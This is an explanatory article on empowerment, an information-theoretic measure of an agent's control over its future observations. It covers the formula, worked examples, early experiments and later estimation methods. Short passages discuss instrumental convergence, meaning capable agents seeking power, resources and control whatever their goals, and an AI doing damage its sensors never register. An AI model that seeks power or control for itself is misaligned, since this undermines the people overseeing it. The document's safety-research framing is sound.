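# Empowerment as a universal objective for agents, and whether it can be made safe

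## Agents, information and what an objective does

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent (an animal, a robot, a computer program) has over what it will observe a little later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They also proposed it as a goal, meaning that an agent with nothing particular to do should seek situations in which it has more of this control. They expected it to suit any agent because its definition doesn't refer to a task.

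There is some tension between finding a goal that could serve every agent and making an AI with that goal safe. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that anyone who is unsure how to act should generally aim for "higher status, more power, money and control". That is reasonable advice for a chimpanzee or a person without plans, but it is also close to what worries people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what humans intend. However, one can also compute empowerment for a person, and researchers have since done a good deal of work on whether a machine would be safer if it raised the person's empowerment instead of its own. Following this work requires a few terms from the study of agents and from information theory.

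### The loop of sensing and acting

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal definition of an agent that is sufficient here. It starts with two finite lists, the actions an agent can emit and the observations it can receive, each with at least two entries. The history is the record of all actions and observations exchanged between agent and environment. An agent is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each action, and an environment is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each observation. The definition doesn't require a body or a purpose, so a thermostat qualifies. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system has agency proper only if observations can change what it does and its actions can change what it observes. Empowerment concerns the influence of actions on observations.

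In *Empowerment*, their second paper of 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv split this exchange into a sensor, an actuator (whatever the agent acts with) and the rest of the system. At each time step, the state of the rest of the system produces a sensor reading, and the agent uses that reading to choose an action. The action and the current state together produce the next state, which produces the next reading. In their 2013 review of the early work, *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani also describe a version with memory, in which older readings can affect the choice of action. In both versions, an action can affect later readings only through the rest of the system.

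The state is everything about the world that affects what happens next. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent's sensors. How much control an agent has depends on whether we look at the state or the observation. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if the sensor registers only the visible page, but different results if the reader also feels their hands move. They also imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the effect, directly or indirectly, you will never know that you have this control, and it doesn't count under their definition.

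Other work counts states, or puts an explicit filter between state and agent. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for example, represents the sensor as a matrix that selects the components of the state the agent seeks to control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) that the distinction disappears if the sensor takes in the whole state. Otherwise it has some bearing on safety, because a machine could do a great deal of damage that never reaches its sensors, and under the 2005 definition that damage would not raise its empowerment.

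### Policies, rewards and horizons

An agent's policy is its rule for acting: for each situation, the probability of each action. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents by trial and error, the agent receives a number after each step, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the usual objective as the expected value of

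Σ γᵗ rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 today. With γ at 1 it counts in full.

An objective of this kind only ranks policies by reward, so anything the designer leaves out of the reward doesn't affect the ranking. If a cleaning robot earns reward for each gram of dirt it picks up, a policy of emptying the bag onto the carpet and starting again ranks above a policy of finishing the room and stopping, even if the designer finds this absurd.

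The horizon is the number of steps ahead over which one computes empowerment. It is a cut-off, unlike discounting, which gives later steps gradually less weight. Changing the horizon can completely change the result. Belikov describes a device that takes two choices, each 0 or 1. After the first choice it always displays 0. After the second it displays 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they matched. With a horizon of one step, an agent about to make the first choice has no control, because the display will be 0 either way. With a horizon of two steps, the agent can make the final display 0 or 1. Adding up the effects of each choice separately would miss this, because neither choice alone predicts the final display if the other is random.

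### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study communication, supplies the unit. Entropy measures how uncertain one is about an outcome before seeing it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The entropy of an event with two outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, is usually written h(p). An event that goes one way nine times in ten has entropy h(0.1), about 0.47 bits. This is lower than the coin's entropy because the result is easier to predict, so observing it provides less information on average.

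Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. It equals the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty about Y that remains once you know X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose a lamp switch has two positions, on and off, and the lamp matches the switch 90% of the time. The rest of the time, the lamp ends up in the opposite state. If someone uses both positions equally often, the lamp is as likely to be lit as dark before you know the position, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once you know the position, the uncertainty left by the 10% chance of a fault is the binary entropy h(0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The difference, 1 − h(0.1), is about 0.53 bits per use of the switch.

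That figure depends on how the person uses it. Someone who chooses "on" nine times in ten will find the lamp lit 82% of the time, so there is less uncertainty about the lamp to begin with, about 0.68 bits, and the mutual information falls to about 0.21 bits. Someone who always chooses "on" gets nothing, since the lamp then varies only through the fault. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case. It is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input distribution can achieve:

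C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x)

This switch has a capacity of 0.53 bits, reached when its positions are used equally often. That is the most anyone could convey with the switch, whereas the 0.21 bits reflect how one particular person uses it. Empowerment is also a capacity, with the agent's next actions as the input and its later observation as the output. Salge and colleagues stress that the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum is used to score a situation, and the agent need not follow it.

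Capacity does not depend on which outcome anybody wants. If a rewired switch does the opposite of its label 90% of the time, the capacity is still 0.53 bits, because someone who watches the lamp can infer the switch's position just as well as before, even though a person who trusts the label will usually get the wrong light. Capacity also counts outcomes only if the agent can tell them apart. Without noise, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes, so two outcomes give 1 bit, eight give 3 bits, and each doubling adds one bit. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived outcome has no control, and its capacity is log₂ 1 = 0.

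Mutual information alone does not measure control, because it is symmetric and so cannot separate cause from effect. If a man takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad, his umbrella is strongly associated with wet streets, though he has no influence on the weather. To measure control, one has to break the link between the action and whatever prompted it. If the man tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to take the umbrella, the association vanishes. Salge and colleagues therefore define empowerment over interventions, in which one sets the actions independently of everything else and observes what follows. This is easy in a simulation, but with records of an agent's ordinary activity, one must first rule out common causes.

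### Motivation before there is a task

The 2005 papers open by objecting that designers had to write and adjust a reward, which the papers call a utility function, for each system and each task, and that the result rarely carried over to the next. Designers can also fit a reward to people's judgements of an agent's behaviour, but people then have to supply those judgements. A newly built agent that hasn't been given a task has no reward at all, so it has no reason to choose one policy over another.

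Animals seem to have got round this problem. An organism gets very little feedback from natural selection during its own lifetime, and one wrong move can be fatal. Klyubin and colleagues argue that populations are too small to have tried more than a fraction of the possible behaviours, so evolution could hardly have prepared a separate response to each situation. A more efficient solution is a proxy that the organism can use on the spot. Salge and colleagues give the example of pain, which makes an animal that touches fire move away without working out its chances of survival. Homeostasis, the regulation of variables such as body temperature or blood sugar, is another such proxy. The mechanism is general, but evolution had to select the variables for each kind of organism, and the Hertfordshire group wanted something that did not need this selection.

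Intrinsic motivation is any drive computed from the agent's own interaction with the world, without a designer setting the reward for a task. Belikov's working criterion is that the reward uses only what the agent observes in its lifetime, and no hidden properties of the environment. The term comes from psychology. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the example of a student who is intrinsically motivated because she does mathematics homework out of interest, unlike a classmate who does it for the grade. The hope for machines, as for the student, is that skills learned for no particular purpose will be useful later. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* adds that such a signal can replace a task-specific reward, which reduces handcrafting, or supplement one.

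Curiosity is the most familiar intrinsic motivation. In one early version, the agent is rewarded for avoiding both what it can already predict and what is too random to predict. Salge and colleagues regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity, a way to identify preferred states once the agent knows the local dynamics. A curious agent has little incentive to stay somewhere it understands well, but an agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to leave if it has plenty of control there. Their introductory example is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. People don't reach this preference by simulating the rest of their lives with and without one.

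The designer still decides which sensors count, which actions are available and how long the horizon is. The examples above show that each of these choices can change the result from no control to full control. But they are choices about the agent, so the designer might hope to make them only once, not for every task.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of empowerment tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

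The measure claim is that one can compute empowerment for any agent. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account are then all instances of one quantity. In principle this looks right, since the definition requires only probabilities linking actions to observations. In practice the computation is hard because the number of action sequences grows very fast with the horizon. An agent with five actions and a horizon of ten steps has 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly ten million. Accepting the measure does not commit anyone to maximising it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study empowerment alongside two other measures and state that they do not claim any of the three is by itself a safe objective for an AI system.

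The bootstrapping claim is that pursuing empowerment helps an agent learn before it has a task. This is an empirical claim, which can be tested by training agents and seeing what they can do afterwards. Salge and colleagues acknowledge one limit that no experiment will remove. An agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a state with little empowerment, even if a user eventually wants that state.

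The convergence claim is that capable agents will tend towards empowerment whatever their goals. Abel and colleagues note that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because it can realise more outcomes. A driver bound for almost any destination will want the full tank, even if empowerment is not the driver's goal. This idea generalises to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Theorems on power-seeking make parts of this claim precise, but they depend on important assumptions.

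The convergence claim matters most for safety, because a designer can prevent an agent from seeking empowerment by leaving it out of the reward only if the claim is false. If it is true, the agent will seek empowerment anyway, and the designer has to find a way to limit this or to direct the agent towards increasing somebody else's control instead of its own.

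## The original definition, 2005 to 2008

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv came to their definition through examples much like the full tank. They objected to writing a new utility function for each task, and they had the same objection to the fitness functions of evolutionary algorithms, programs that breed candidate designs and keep the ones that score best. They wanted one function that would be both local and universal. It would be local in that an agent could work it out from what might happen in the next few steps, without knowing the whole world or remembering a long past. It would be universal in that the same function would apply to any species or machine, though its values would depend on the agent's body and surroundings.

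They found a model for such a function in the board game Othello. Play improved greatly when people discovered mobility, the number of moves open to a player in a given position. A player with more moves is better off on average, so all else being equal, players should seek mobility. In their second 2005 paper they applied the same idea to their other examples, sugar, rank and money, which have little else in common but all give their owner more options. A bacterium surrounded by sugar survives longer and so can get to more places, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more things.

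Counting moves is generally too crude, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have different results on different occasions. Channel capacity deals with both problems, but it still requires a decision about what counts as a result. Klyubin and colleagues followed the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that animals perceive a place by what they can do there, and only secondarily, if at all, as geometry. They therefore treated results as different only if the agent can sense the difference. Gibson had rejected Shannon's theory as an account of perception because the world does not try to communicate with anybody. Klyubin and colleagues answered that the mathematics doesn't need a sender with intentions, only probabilities linking one variable to another.

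### The formula

The 2005 papers define n-step empowerment as

E = max I(Aₜⁿ ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all distributions p(aₜⁿ)

Here t is the present time step and n is the horizon. Aₜⁿ is the sequence of actions from step t to step t + n − 1. The formula treats this sequence as one choice, so an agent with three moves and a horizon of two has nine choices. Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading that follows the last action, and I is the mutual information between the action sequence and that reading. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(aₜⁿ) on the possible sequences. The agent's body and the world determine p(sₜ₊ₙ | aₜⁿ), the probability of each final reading given each sequence.

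Only the final reading counts in this version, although the second 2005 paper notes that one could instead use the whole series of readings or the agent's memory.

The formula gives one figure for the agent, averaged over the states it might start from. Comparing situations requires a separate calculation for each starting state, and these results can differ greatly from the overall figure. Suppose an electrician rewires a lamp switch at random each night, so that its positions are reversed on half of all days. If you don't know today's wiring, the capacity is 0 bits, because the lamp is as likely to be lit as dark whichever position you choose. Knowing the wiring gives you perfect control, and the capacity is then 1 bit. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) covers such cases with contextual empowerment, the average over whatever the agent can tell about its situation, and shows that knowing more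 about the context never lowers the figure. An agent that uses empowerment to decide where to go needs a version of this kind because a single overall figure cannot rank one state above another, as *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) points out.

In a deterministic world the formula becomes much simpler. Salge and colleagues give the derivation. The mutual information is H(S) − H(S|A). If each sequence leads to exactly one reading, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the reading, so H(S|A) = 0 and only H(S) is left. This entropy is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. The agent can always arrange that, by picking one sequence for each reading and using the chosen sequences equally often. With N reachable readings the entropy is then log₂ N, so

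E = log₂ N

Having several routes to the same reading adds nothing.

This shortcut doesn't work with noise, so researchers use a procedure that Blahut and Arimoto published in 1972. It starts by giving every sequence the same probability. It then compares the readings each sequence tends to produce with the average over all sequences, shifts probability towards sequences whose readings differ more from that average, and repeats until the result stops changing.

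### A corridor of five cells

For example, an agent in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, can move left, stay or move right. If it tries to move into an end wall, it stays where it is. The horizon is two steps, and the sensor gives the agent's exact cell.

From the middle cell, the nine possible sequences between them lead to all five cells, so empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From cell 1, the agent can finish only in cells 1, 2 or 3, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

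The maximisation makes a small difference even here. From the middle, one sequence ends in cell 1, two in cell 2, three in cell 3, two in cell 4 and one in cell 5. If the agent used the nine sequences equally often, it would end up in the middle most often, and the mutual information would be 2.20 bits. The maximum is 2.32 bits, which the agent reaches only when the five destinations are equally likely.

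If the sensor instead has only two readings, "cells 1–2" and "cells 3–5", the agent can produce either one from the middle cell, so its empowerment there is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Its empowerment is also 1 bit at cell 1, where it can produce either reading by staying put or moving right twice.

| Starting cell | Cells within two steps | Exact sensor (bits) | Two-reading sensor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
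| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.32 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1.58 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in the sensor. With the exact sensor, an agent that seeks empowerment heads for the middle, and the two ends are equally bad. With the coarse sensor, the agent has no reason to prefer the middle to cell 1, but it will leave cell 5, where two moves cannot change the reading.

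### Potential and exercised control

If an agent in the middle cell always moves right twice, the mutual information between its actions and its final position is zero, because neither varies. Its empowerment is still 2.32 bits, because empowerment is defined by what the agent could do. Klyubin and colleagues describe computing it as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left.

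Later writers therefore distinguish potential empowerment from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the capacity itself, which is the mutual information when actions are distributed to maximise it. Effective empowerment is the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. *Active Inference* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example from Polani. A footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves only one option, which reduces the player's effective empowerment but not their potential empowerment.

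The original definition uses the potential version, so two robots with the same body in the same place have the same empowerment, even if one runs a program that never moves. An agent that maximises empowerment will go where it has many options, but nothing in the formula rewards it for using them. One can compute the measure without knowing the agent's plans, which makes it suitable for an agent that doesn't have any yet.

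*Active Inference* also distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has. If the button at a crossing is not connected to the lights, a pedestrian may have 1 bit of subjective empowerment over the lights but no objective empowerment. An agent can act only based on its own model of the world, so in practice it maximises subjective empowerment.

### Grid worlds and mazes

The first experiments in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* used an infinite grid of squares. The agent could move to any of the four neighbouring squares or do nothing, and it sensed its own position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares. With a horizon of five, it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere on the grid.

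Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on one square. If the agent could not move the box, it blocked the agent's way, and empowerment fell slightly near it, to as low as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable squares instead of 61. If the agent could push the box and sense its position, empowerment rose near the box, to as much as 7.79 bits. Two routes to the same square now counted as different results if they left the box in different places, which gave about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box. The formula contained nothing specific to boxes, but it produced avoidance when the box was fixed and attraction when the agent could both push and sense it.

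They also used a 10 × 10 maze. With a horizon of ten steps, empowerment ranged from 4.50 bits in the dead ends to 6.41 bits in the best-placed cells. It tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average walking distance to all the others, so calculating only ten steps ahead was enough to identify cells that were central to the whole maze. *On Preferred States of Agents*, a 2008 follow-up by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, found a strong correlation between empowerment and closeness centrality, a standard measure of how near a point in a network is to all the others. They tested a grid world and a scale-free network, in which a few points have very many links.

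This is the best early evidence that a local measure can stand in for a global one, but it depends on the world being much the same throughout. Salge and colleagues report that the relationship failed in a grid with a pushable box when the box lay beyond the agent's horizon. By 2013, nobody had worked out which worlds have the property.

### Evolving sensors and actuators

An agent can raise its empowerment by moving or by having a different body. The second 2005 paper studied changes to the body. The researchers placed a source at the centre of a grid, with a signal that weakened with the square of the distance. The agent's sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around the agent, and its reading identified the detector with the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm added and removed detectors for 1,000 generations, keeping the layouts that scored highest on four-step empowerment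 minus a tiny penalty for each detector.

The best layout depended on the agent's distance from the source. When the agent was ten cells away, the detectors formed a blob over the source that gave the agent its approximate position, and empowerment was 4.32 bits, the most that 20 readings allow. At twenty cells, the detectors formed an arc that gave only the direction of the source, and empowerment was 3.25 bits. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues repeated the experiment at every distance from 0 to 20 cells and found that the best layout changed abruptly from a blob to an arc at about 12. Arcs were already present in the population at shorter distances, but they scored lower than blobs.

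The reverse experiment fixed a sensor with 16 readings and evolved the actions, allowing up to ten different jumps of no more than four cells in each direction. Near the source, four different jumps were enough to reach the maximum of 4 bits. Far from it, the best agents had only two or three and scored 2.81 bits, because no sequence of four jumps could take them to the other side. Repeated runs produced many different sets of jumps with identical scores, whereas several of the sensor layouts were almost the same each time. The researchers explained that an agent chooses its actions freely and can manage with almost any set, but a sensor has to fit the structure of the world. They expected energy costs, which the simulation left out, to narrow the choice of actuators in real animals.

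The evolved bodies suited their surroundings as measured by the formula, but not necessarily in the ordinary sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal living in complete darkness. Selection for empowerment would remove its eyes if having them had any drawback. But if the animal could produce a flash that its own eyes detected, selection would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing did the animal any good.

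### Balancing a pole

The most persuasive result comes from *Keep Your Options Open*. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and a controller can push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. Engineers use this system to test learning algorithms, normally with a reward for keeping the pole upright, but Klyubin and colleagues gave no such reward. They computed empowerment over ten pushes, which took 0.6 seconds in total, and used the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 bins, as the sensor reading.

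If the pole leans too far, it ends up flat whatever the controller does, and empowerment is zero. Among motionless states, the upright pole has the most empowerment. When the researchers let the pole start with some speed, they found a few states that scored up to 0.07 bits higher, in which the pole was leaning but already swinging back towards the vertical. However, the system cannot reach these states under its own power.

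At each step, the controller chose the push that led to the state with the highest expected ten-step empowerment, which kept the pole balanced. The researchers describe this as homeostasis without a set point, because the system held the angle steady without being given a target value.

The designers arguably picked the task when they made the pole's angle the only thing the agent could sense. An agent that sensed only the cart's position could move the cart nearly as well with the pole lying flat, so it would presumably have had much less reason to keep the pole up. The paper does not test this, but it does consider a different counterexample, a user who wants the pole to fall to the right. Maximizing empowerment would not achieve that goal. On this view, though, a state with high empowerment is a good place to wait for instructions, because an agent holding the pole upright can drop it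 to the right at once, while an agent whose pole has fallen cannot easily raise it.

### A robot and a book

The only physical robot in this early work was an AIBO, Sony's robot dog. It lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, and an infrared sensor in the head then measured the distance to whatever was in front. At intervals during a run of 1,000 tilts, the researchers put a book in front of the robot for 100 tilts.

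They sorted the angles and distances into 2 to 15 bins each and computed empowerment from the record. Empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits, depending on the bins, when they ignored the book. It rose to between 0.61 and 2.15 bits when they took into account whether the book was there, because the book changes how a tilt affects the reading. They then used an evolutionary search to look for a two-state memory, updated from the robot's own actions and readings, that would raise empowerment as much as possible. When the book made a substantial difference, the best memories usually raised empowerment almost as much as knowing directly whether the book was there, so the search had found a way to detect the book using only data from inside the robot.

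The demonstration is modest because the robot's head moved at random throughout, the search ran on recorded data, and the researchers had arranged for only the book to change.

### Several agents in one world

Most of these worlds contained a single agent. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, put several into one grid and found that empowerment peaked at a compromise between the agents' freedom and the constraints they placed on each other. Salge and colleagues explain this compromise for agents that sense only how many others are in each direction. Such an agent has nothing to sense when alone and no room to move in a crowd. Agents that evolved to maximise their own empowerment formed structures between these extremes. But in other scenarios, one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing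 another's.

### What the designer still decides

The claim of universality rests on the fact that all these experiments use one formula. *Keep Your Options Open* states that empowerment is determined in the same way every time, but only once one has fixed a fairly long list of things: the system, the agent, its sensors and actuators, their resolution and the horizon.

The choice of sensor has the clearest effect. Adding a sensor for the box turned a flat map into one with a peak, and the coarse sensor in the corridor removed the advantage of the middle. Salge and colleagues suggest using this to steer an agent, for example by computing empowerment from a location sensor alone to make the agent concentrate on changing its location. This sounds useful, but it lets a designer reintroduce something very like a task through the choice of sensor.

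The resolution used to measure an agent's position can make equivalent positions appear to differ in empowerment. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent on a line that moves 0.2 units at a time, with positions rounded to whole numbers. At 1.0, a move either way still rounds to 1. At 1.5, a move left rounds to 1 and a move right rounds to 2, so the agent appears to have more control there, although the line is the same everywhere. The difference is genuine if the agent's real sensor works this way, but an artefact if the rounding is only for the programmer's convenience. Leaving positions unrounded doesn't avoid the problem, because the capacity is infinite with perfectly precise sensors and no noise. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly includes a resolution convention in the definition, along with an energy cost for actions.

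Stronger actuators can reverse an agent's preference between two states. In pendulum simulations that Salge and colleagues review, an agent with a weak motor swung the pendulum up and held it there, where small pushes have large effects. With a strong enough motor, the agent left the pendulum hanging, because the motor could drive it from there to any position.

Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable. In the corridor, a horizon of one step gives the three inner cells the same score, 1.58 bits, so the agent has no reason to seek the middle. At four steps it can reach every cell from every other, so all five score 2.32 bits and it has no reason to move. Only a horizon of two singles out the middle cell, because at three steps its two neighbours can reach all five cells as well. If an agent can do everything from everywhere, every place has the same score, which Salge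 and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". The scores are also equal if an agent's sensor records every action it has taken, because every sequence then gives a different reading wherever it starts.

A short horizon causes a different problem, because it leaves out later gains in empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a predator, which loses empowerment in the short term because chasing prey takes energy and time. If it catches the prey, it lives longer and can do more, so the chase increases its empowerment over a long enough horizon. They suggest that, with a long horizon, empowerment would explain most pursuit of particular targets by creatures that have to keep themselves alive. But if researchers can choose the horizon after seeing the behaviour, it is hard to name any successful behaviour that empowerment fails to explain. They would have to fix the horizon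 first to test whether organisms act as if they maximised empowerment.

The last choice was to make the formula open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions in advance and cannot react to what it observes along the way. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs. Someone upstairs sets their switch at random, and then you may flip yours. If you must decide before seeing the lamp, it is equally likely to end up lit or dark whatever you do, so your empowerment is 0 bits. If you can look first, you can choose whether it ends up lit or dark, so your empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios and to require much more computation. Abel and colleagues instead start from a later closed-loop version, because it is more general.

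The formula is universal, but the preferences it produces depend on the designer's choices. Two designers could build the same robot, choose different sensors or horizons for the calculation, and get agents that seek different places. In their 2005 abstracts, Klyubin and colleagues made a slightly weaker claim than in their titles, calling empowerment a "rather universal" function. None of the experiments from 2005 to 2008 kept one agent's settings fixed across a range of tasks, so the hope that a designer could choose them once per agent remained untested.

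## Training agents on empowerment, 2011 to 2026

Most of the early experiments used small worlds whose rules the researchers already knew. The bootstrapping claim, that pursuing empowerment helps an agent before it has a task, needs testing in larger worlds, where the agent has to learn what its actions do. Computing empowerment exactly is impractical in those worlds, so much of the later research is about estimating it efficiently enough to use in training.

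### The cost of looking ahead

An agent with k actions and a horizon of n steps has kⁿ action sequences. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2010) put the number of comparisons in each round of the Blahut-Arimoto procedure at the square of that number, because the procedure compares the outcomes of each sequence with those of all the others. With five actions, a horizon of three steps gives 125 sequences and requires 15,625 comparisons per round for each starting state, while a horizon of ten steps requires about 95 trillion.

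In each round, the procedure computes a score for every sequence a:

d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) ln [p(s′|a) / p(s′)], summed over the outcomes s′

The score d(a) measures how much the outcomes of sequence a differ from the average outcome. The procedure then multiplies the sequence's probability by e^d(a) and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

Jung and colleagues give an example that shows why the maximisation is worth the computation. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, because the outcome is nearly always the same. In the first round, the procedure multiplies the probability of each common action by 1/0.99 and that of the rare action by 1/0.01. After rescaling, the rare action has a probability of one half and the other 99 share the rest. The mutual information is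 now 1 bit, which is the capacity, because the agent can reach only two states.

It would take less computation to assume uniform choice, but the result can be badly wrong, and the error can grow with the horizon. In another of their examples, an agent has two distinct options, but most long action sequences lead to a state it cannot leave. At five steps, uniform choice gives the equivalent of 1.14 options, while maximising still gives 2.

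### Pendulums, bicycles and acrobots

In a 2011 paper, Jung and colleagues applied empowerment to physical systems, in which positions and speeds vary continuously. The sum over states then becomes an integral, which they approximated with 200 random samples per action sequence. They also had to add noise to the simulated motion, because otherwise every sequence would have led to a slightly different state and empowerment would have been at its maximum everywhere.

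At each step, their agent predicted the state that each available action would produce and took the action leading to the highest empowerment. They first tried this on a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. The agent received no reward for being upright, but with five possible forces and a horizon of three steps, it swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced. It did so almost as directly as a controller the researchers had optimised for this task.

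A simulated bicycle was harder because it had two controls, the rider's lean and the handlebar. If the bicycle tilted by more than 12 degrees, it counted as fallen and no action had any further effect, so its empowerment was zero. The agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and in some of the failures no controller could have prevented the fall.

The third system was the acrobot, two hinged rods that resemble a gymnast hanging from a bar, with a motor only at the hips. The agent swung it into a handstand and held it there. This result depended partly on a ready-made "balance" action, supplied by the designers, that worked only near the handstand. The agent's two other actions, full force in either direction, were too coarse for balancing.

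The researchers also looked informally for the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour in each system, and set the noise and step length by trial and error. The reward didn't specify a task, but knowing the task helped them choose these settings. They describe all three systems as survival problems, in which the agent has to keep the system within a stable region, and consider empowerment particularly well suited to such problems.

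### Guessing the action from the outcome

These methods still list every sequence. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by turning the estimate into a guessing game that a neural network can learn. For a given starting state, the mutual information between the action sequence A and the final state S′ is

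I(A;S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′)

The first term is easy to compute because the agent chooses its own distribution of actions. The second is the uncertainty about which actions produced a given result, and it depends on the true probability p(a|s′), which nobody knows. Mohamed and Rezende replace it with a guess, q(a|s′), from a network called the decoder. On average, the logarithm of a guessed probability cannot exceed that of the true one, so

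I(A;S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A|S′)]

where E is the average over actions and the results that follow. This is a variational lower bound, originally due to Barber and Agakov, and it becomes exact when the decoder's guesses equal the true probabilities. Theorists have since used the variational form in work on AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power.

The lamp matches its switch 90% of the time. If someone uses both switch positions equally often, a decoder that sees the lamp and assigns a 90% probability to the matching position gives a bound of 0.53 bits, which is the true value. The bound falls to 0.20 bits if the decoder assigns 60%, and to 0.32 bits if it assigns 99%, because inaccurate probabilities can only lower the estimate.

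Training alternates between two steps. First, the decoder learns from records of past behaviour to predict which actions led from one state to another. Then the distribution of actions shifts towards sequences that the decoder can identify from their results. Both networks build up a sequence one action at a time, so neither needs a list of every possible sequence. A further output learns to predict a state's empowerment directly, so later estimates need little computation. Mohamed and Rezende report that the resulting behaviour matched the exact computation where they could check it, and that the method also worked from images.

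The agent doesn't have to work out the environment's probabilities, because it can estimate the average in the bound from samples of what happened. Belikov explains why guessing backwards is usually easier than predicting forwards. In a simple grid world, only one action can explain a move from one cell to the next, but an agent in the middle could go to any of four cells.

Belikov also turns the bound into a reward for each step, log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s), where q is the decoder and π is the agent's policy. On average, this reward is at most the agent's effective empowerment, which is at most its potential empowerment. A low reward may therefore mean that the agent has little control, that its policy makes little use of the control it has, or that its decoder is poor. An agent trained on this reward could avoid a state with many options because its decoder hadn't yet learned to recognise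 them.

### Linear channels and water-filling

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, objected that variational estimates needed a great deal of data, were often unstable in training and could be biased. They turned to one of the few continuous channels whose capacity is easy to compute:

O = G(s)A + noise

Here O is the observation, A is the action sequence written as a list of numbers, and G(s) is a matrix that gives how strongly, starting from state s, each action affects each part of the observation. The noise follows a bell curve. Earlier work had assumed that the designer knew the matrix, but Zhao and colleagues trained a network to learn it from experience. Real systems are rarely linear, so other networks first converted observations and actions into coordinates in which the linear formula held approximately.

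A standard decomposition splits such a channel into independent directions. Direction i has a gain gᵢ, which measures how strongly the agent can affect it relative to the noise, and the agent divides a limited budget of power among the directions. With pᵢ as the share spent on direction i, the capacity is

C = ½ Σ log₂(1 + gᵢpᵢ)

with the shares chosen to make this as large as possible. The solution is known as water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor is at height 1/gᵢ in each direction, and the depth of the water there is the power to spend. With gains of 4 and 1 and a budget of 1, the best split is 0.875 and 0.125, for a capacity of 1.17 bits. Splitting the budget equally gives only 1.08 bits. If the budget is only 0.5, the water doesn't reach the second direction, and all of the power goes to the first.

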